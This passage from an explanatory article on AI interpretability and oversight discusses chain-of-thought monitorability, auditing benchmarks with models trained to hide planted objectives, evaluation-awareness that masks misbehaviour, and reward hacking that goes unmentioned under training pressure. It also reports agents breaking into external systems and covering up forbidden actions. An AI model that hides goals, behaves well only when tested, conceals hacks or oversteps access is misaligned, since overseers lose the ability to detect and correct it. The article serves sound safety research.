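Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning on long problems, and the early reports that it thinks in neuralese were wrong. But depth limits only the number of consecutive steps, and a better-trained model may accomplish more in each step, so the figure is compatible with a large increase in how much reasoning Astra can do without writing it out.

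Researchers disagree about what caused the decline. OpenAI attributes it mainly to greater capability, and says that the architecture had little effect and that training put no direct pressure on the chain of thought. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) also questions whether recurrent depth has much to do with hidden reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend, and that it is concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model. It also points out that OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying one, because a developer can abandon an architecture or correct a training mistake but will not want to make the next model less capable.

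Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice has developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

### Auditing benchmarks

Interpretability researchers test usefulness with auditing benchmarks. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who do not know the flaw try to discover it. Some investigators have the tool under test and others do not, so the difference in their success rates measures how much the tool helps.

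*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind with human investigators. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, then gave it to four teams. Three teams discovered this objective using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not discover the objective. This suggests that access matters, but the successful teams had several advantages at once, and a comparison of only four teams cannot show which one was decisive.

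*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made larger comparisons possible by using an AI agent as the investigator. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users' opinions or opposing the regulation of AI. The researchers trained the models not to confess when asked. The agent did best with tools that needed no access to activations, especially ones that used another model to generate varied prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped. Some tools that gave informative output on their own did not help the agent, which may have ignored the relevant clue or failed to pick it out from the rest of the output.

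A score on this kind of benchmark depends on the combination of tool, investigator and flaw, so these results do not rank the tools permanently. Natural language autoencoders raised an agent's success rate in Anthropic's later auditing game, where other interpretability tools had not. The same explanations may also become useful to a better investigator without becoming more accurate.

Researchers have also used interpretability on problems that nobody planted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations and subtracted a direction associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need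 a complete account of how the model recognises tests to run this experiment. Subtracting a direction can also disrupt a model, so this kind of evidence is convincing only if subtracting unrelated directions of the same size does not have a similar effect.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI apply sparse autoencoders to a related problem. Their team's earlier method compared a model before and after a harmful round of training and selected the features whose activations had changed most. These features give investigators a short list of possible causes to test.

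### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It mainly aims to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will also continue some basic research on how models think and generalise.

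Lindsey gives several reasons for this standard. The team expects monitors that read only a model's text and actions to become less reliable, as the results for Mythos 5.2 and Astra suggest, so it wants monitors that read activations. There are also more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Finally, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while methods that put activations into words have worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them. Lindsey does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

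Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues had been disappointed by progress in reverse-engineering whole networks, and proposed measuring research by tasks with a checkable result, such as discovering a model's hidden goal. They argue that without such tasks, researchers can easily do work that makes no real progress. The partly randomised autoencoders that scored nearly as well as trained ones illustrate this danger.

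### Known flaws and unknown ones

Usefulness is easiest to measure when researchers already know what there is to find, but success in those cases may not carry over to others. Researchers usually plant a flaw through a short, concentrated round of training, which may leave clearer traces than gradual development would. In AuditBench, the agent's success varied greatly with the method used to plant the behaviour. Unintended flaws could differ from planted ones at least as much as flaws planted by different methods differ from each other.

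Investigators in such a benchmark also know that there is a flaw to find. Suppose 10 of 1,000 real models have a serious flaw, and investigators using a tool report a flaw in 90% of the flawed models and 5% of the sound ones. They would correctly flag 9 models and wrongly flag about 50. A benchmark containing only flawed models would measure the 90% detection rate but not the 5% false-positive rate. Benchmarks therefore need to include sound models and let investigators report that they found nothing.

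Real incidents provide some evidence beyond tests with planted flaws. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, says the inquiry relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. An incident like this shows what the chains of thought helped people find, but usually not what relevant information was missing from them.

The same difficulty affects trends, because the number of flags alone can't show whether a model behaves better or its misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The same ratio would appear if each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases from Sol and 40 from Astra. Harder detection probably does not explain the whole difference, since OpenAI has other evidence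 that Astra is better aligned, and monitors that see actions still work well on it.

Explanations can also become less useful for oversight when developers train on them. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought. Signs of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) became 26% more common in the solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

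Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to avoid this by training without a monitor. They reward a chain of thought for how much information it carries about the model's output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because training had compressed it. The reward does not require the text to describe how the model produced the output, so it may make reasoning more useful for prediction without making it more faithful.

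### Should usefulness replace faithfulness?

For explanations written for users, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a related standard, actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take action. They argue that a self-explanation whose faithfulness is doubtful can still be highly actionable if people treat it as an argument. A medical model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor, who can check each point against the patient's records whether or not it produced the model's own preference. Different models could also be used to make the case for different conclusions, which would show the doctor considerations that a single explanation would leave out.

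This works only if the reader can evaluate the argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They also recognise that some uses require a true account, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That claim is too strong for their own medical example, but it is right for audits and appeals, where people want to know why the system decided as it did. They hold that actionability should complement faithfulness, because an explanation can be faithful and still too technical to use.

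The case for going further and dropping faithfulness as the goal is largely that usefulness is easier to measure. Researchers can check whether an auditor found the planted flaw, while faithfulness measures often disagree and may do no better than chance when tested against known answers. Researchers can also use a common task to compare tools as different as a circuit and a paragraph of text. Oversight also rarely needs a full account of the computation. Natural language autoencoders have helped auditors even though many of their specific claims are false, because an auditor can treat each claim as a lead and test it.

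But testing a lead means checking whether it is true of the model, so faithfulness still matters. Faithfulness also matters for repairs. Suppose an explanation attributes a model's cheating to a phrase in the prompt when the real cause is its training. Deleting the phrase might stop the cheating in the test cases but not elsewhere. A tool's past success gives no reason to trust it on a new model or a new kind of flaw unless researchers know what it detects and why.

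An auditor can tolerate some false leads, since they mostly just waste time. But a person refused credit usually cannot test the reason given on the notice. If it is false, they may spend a year correcting something that played no part in the decision.
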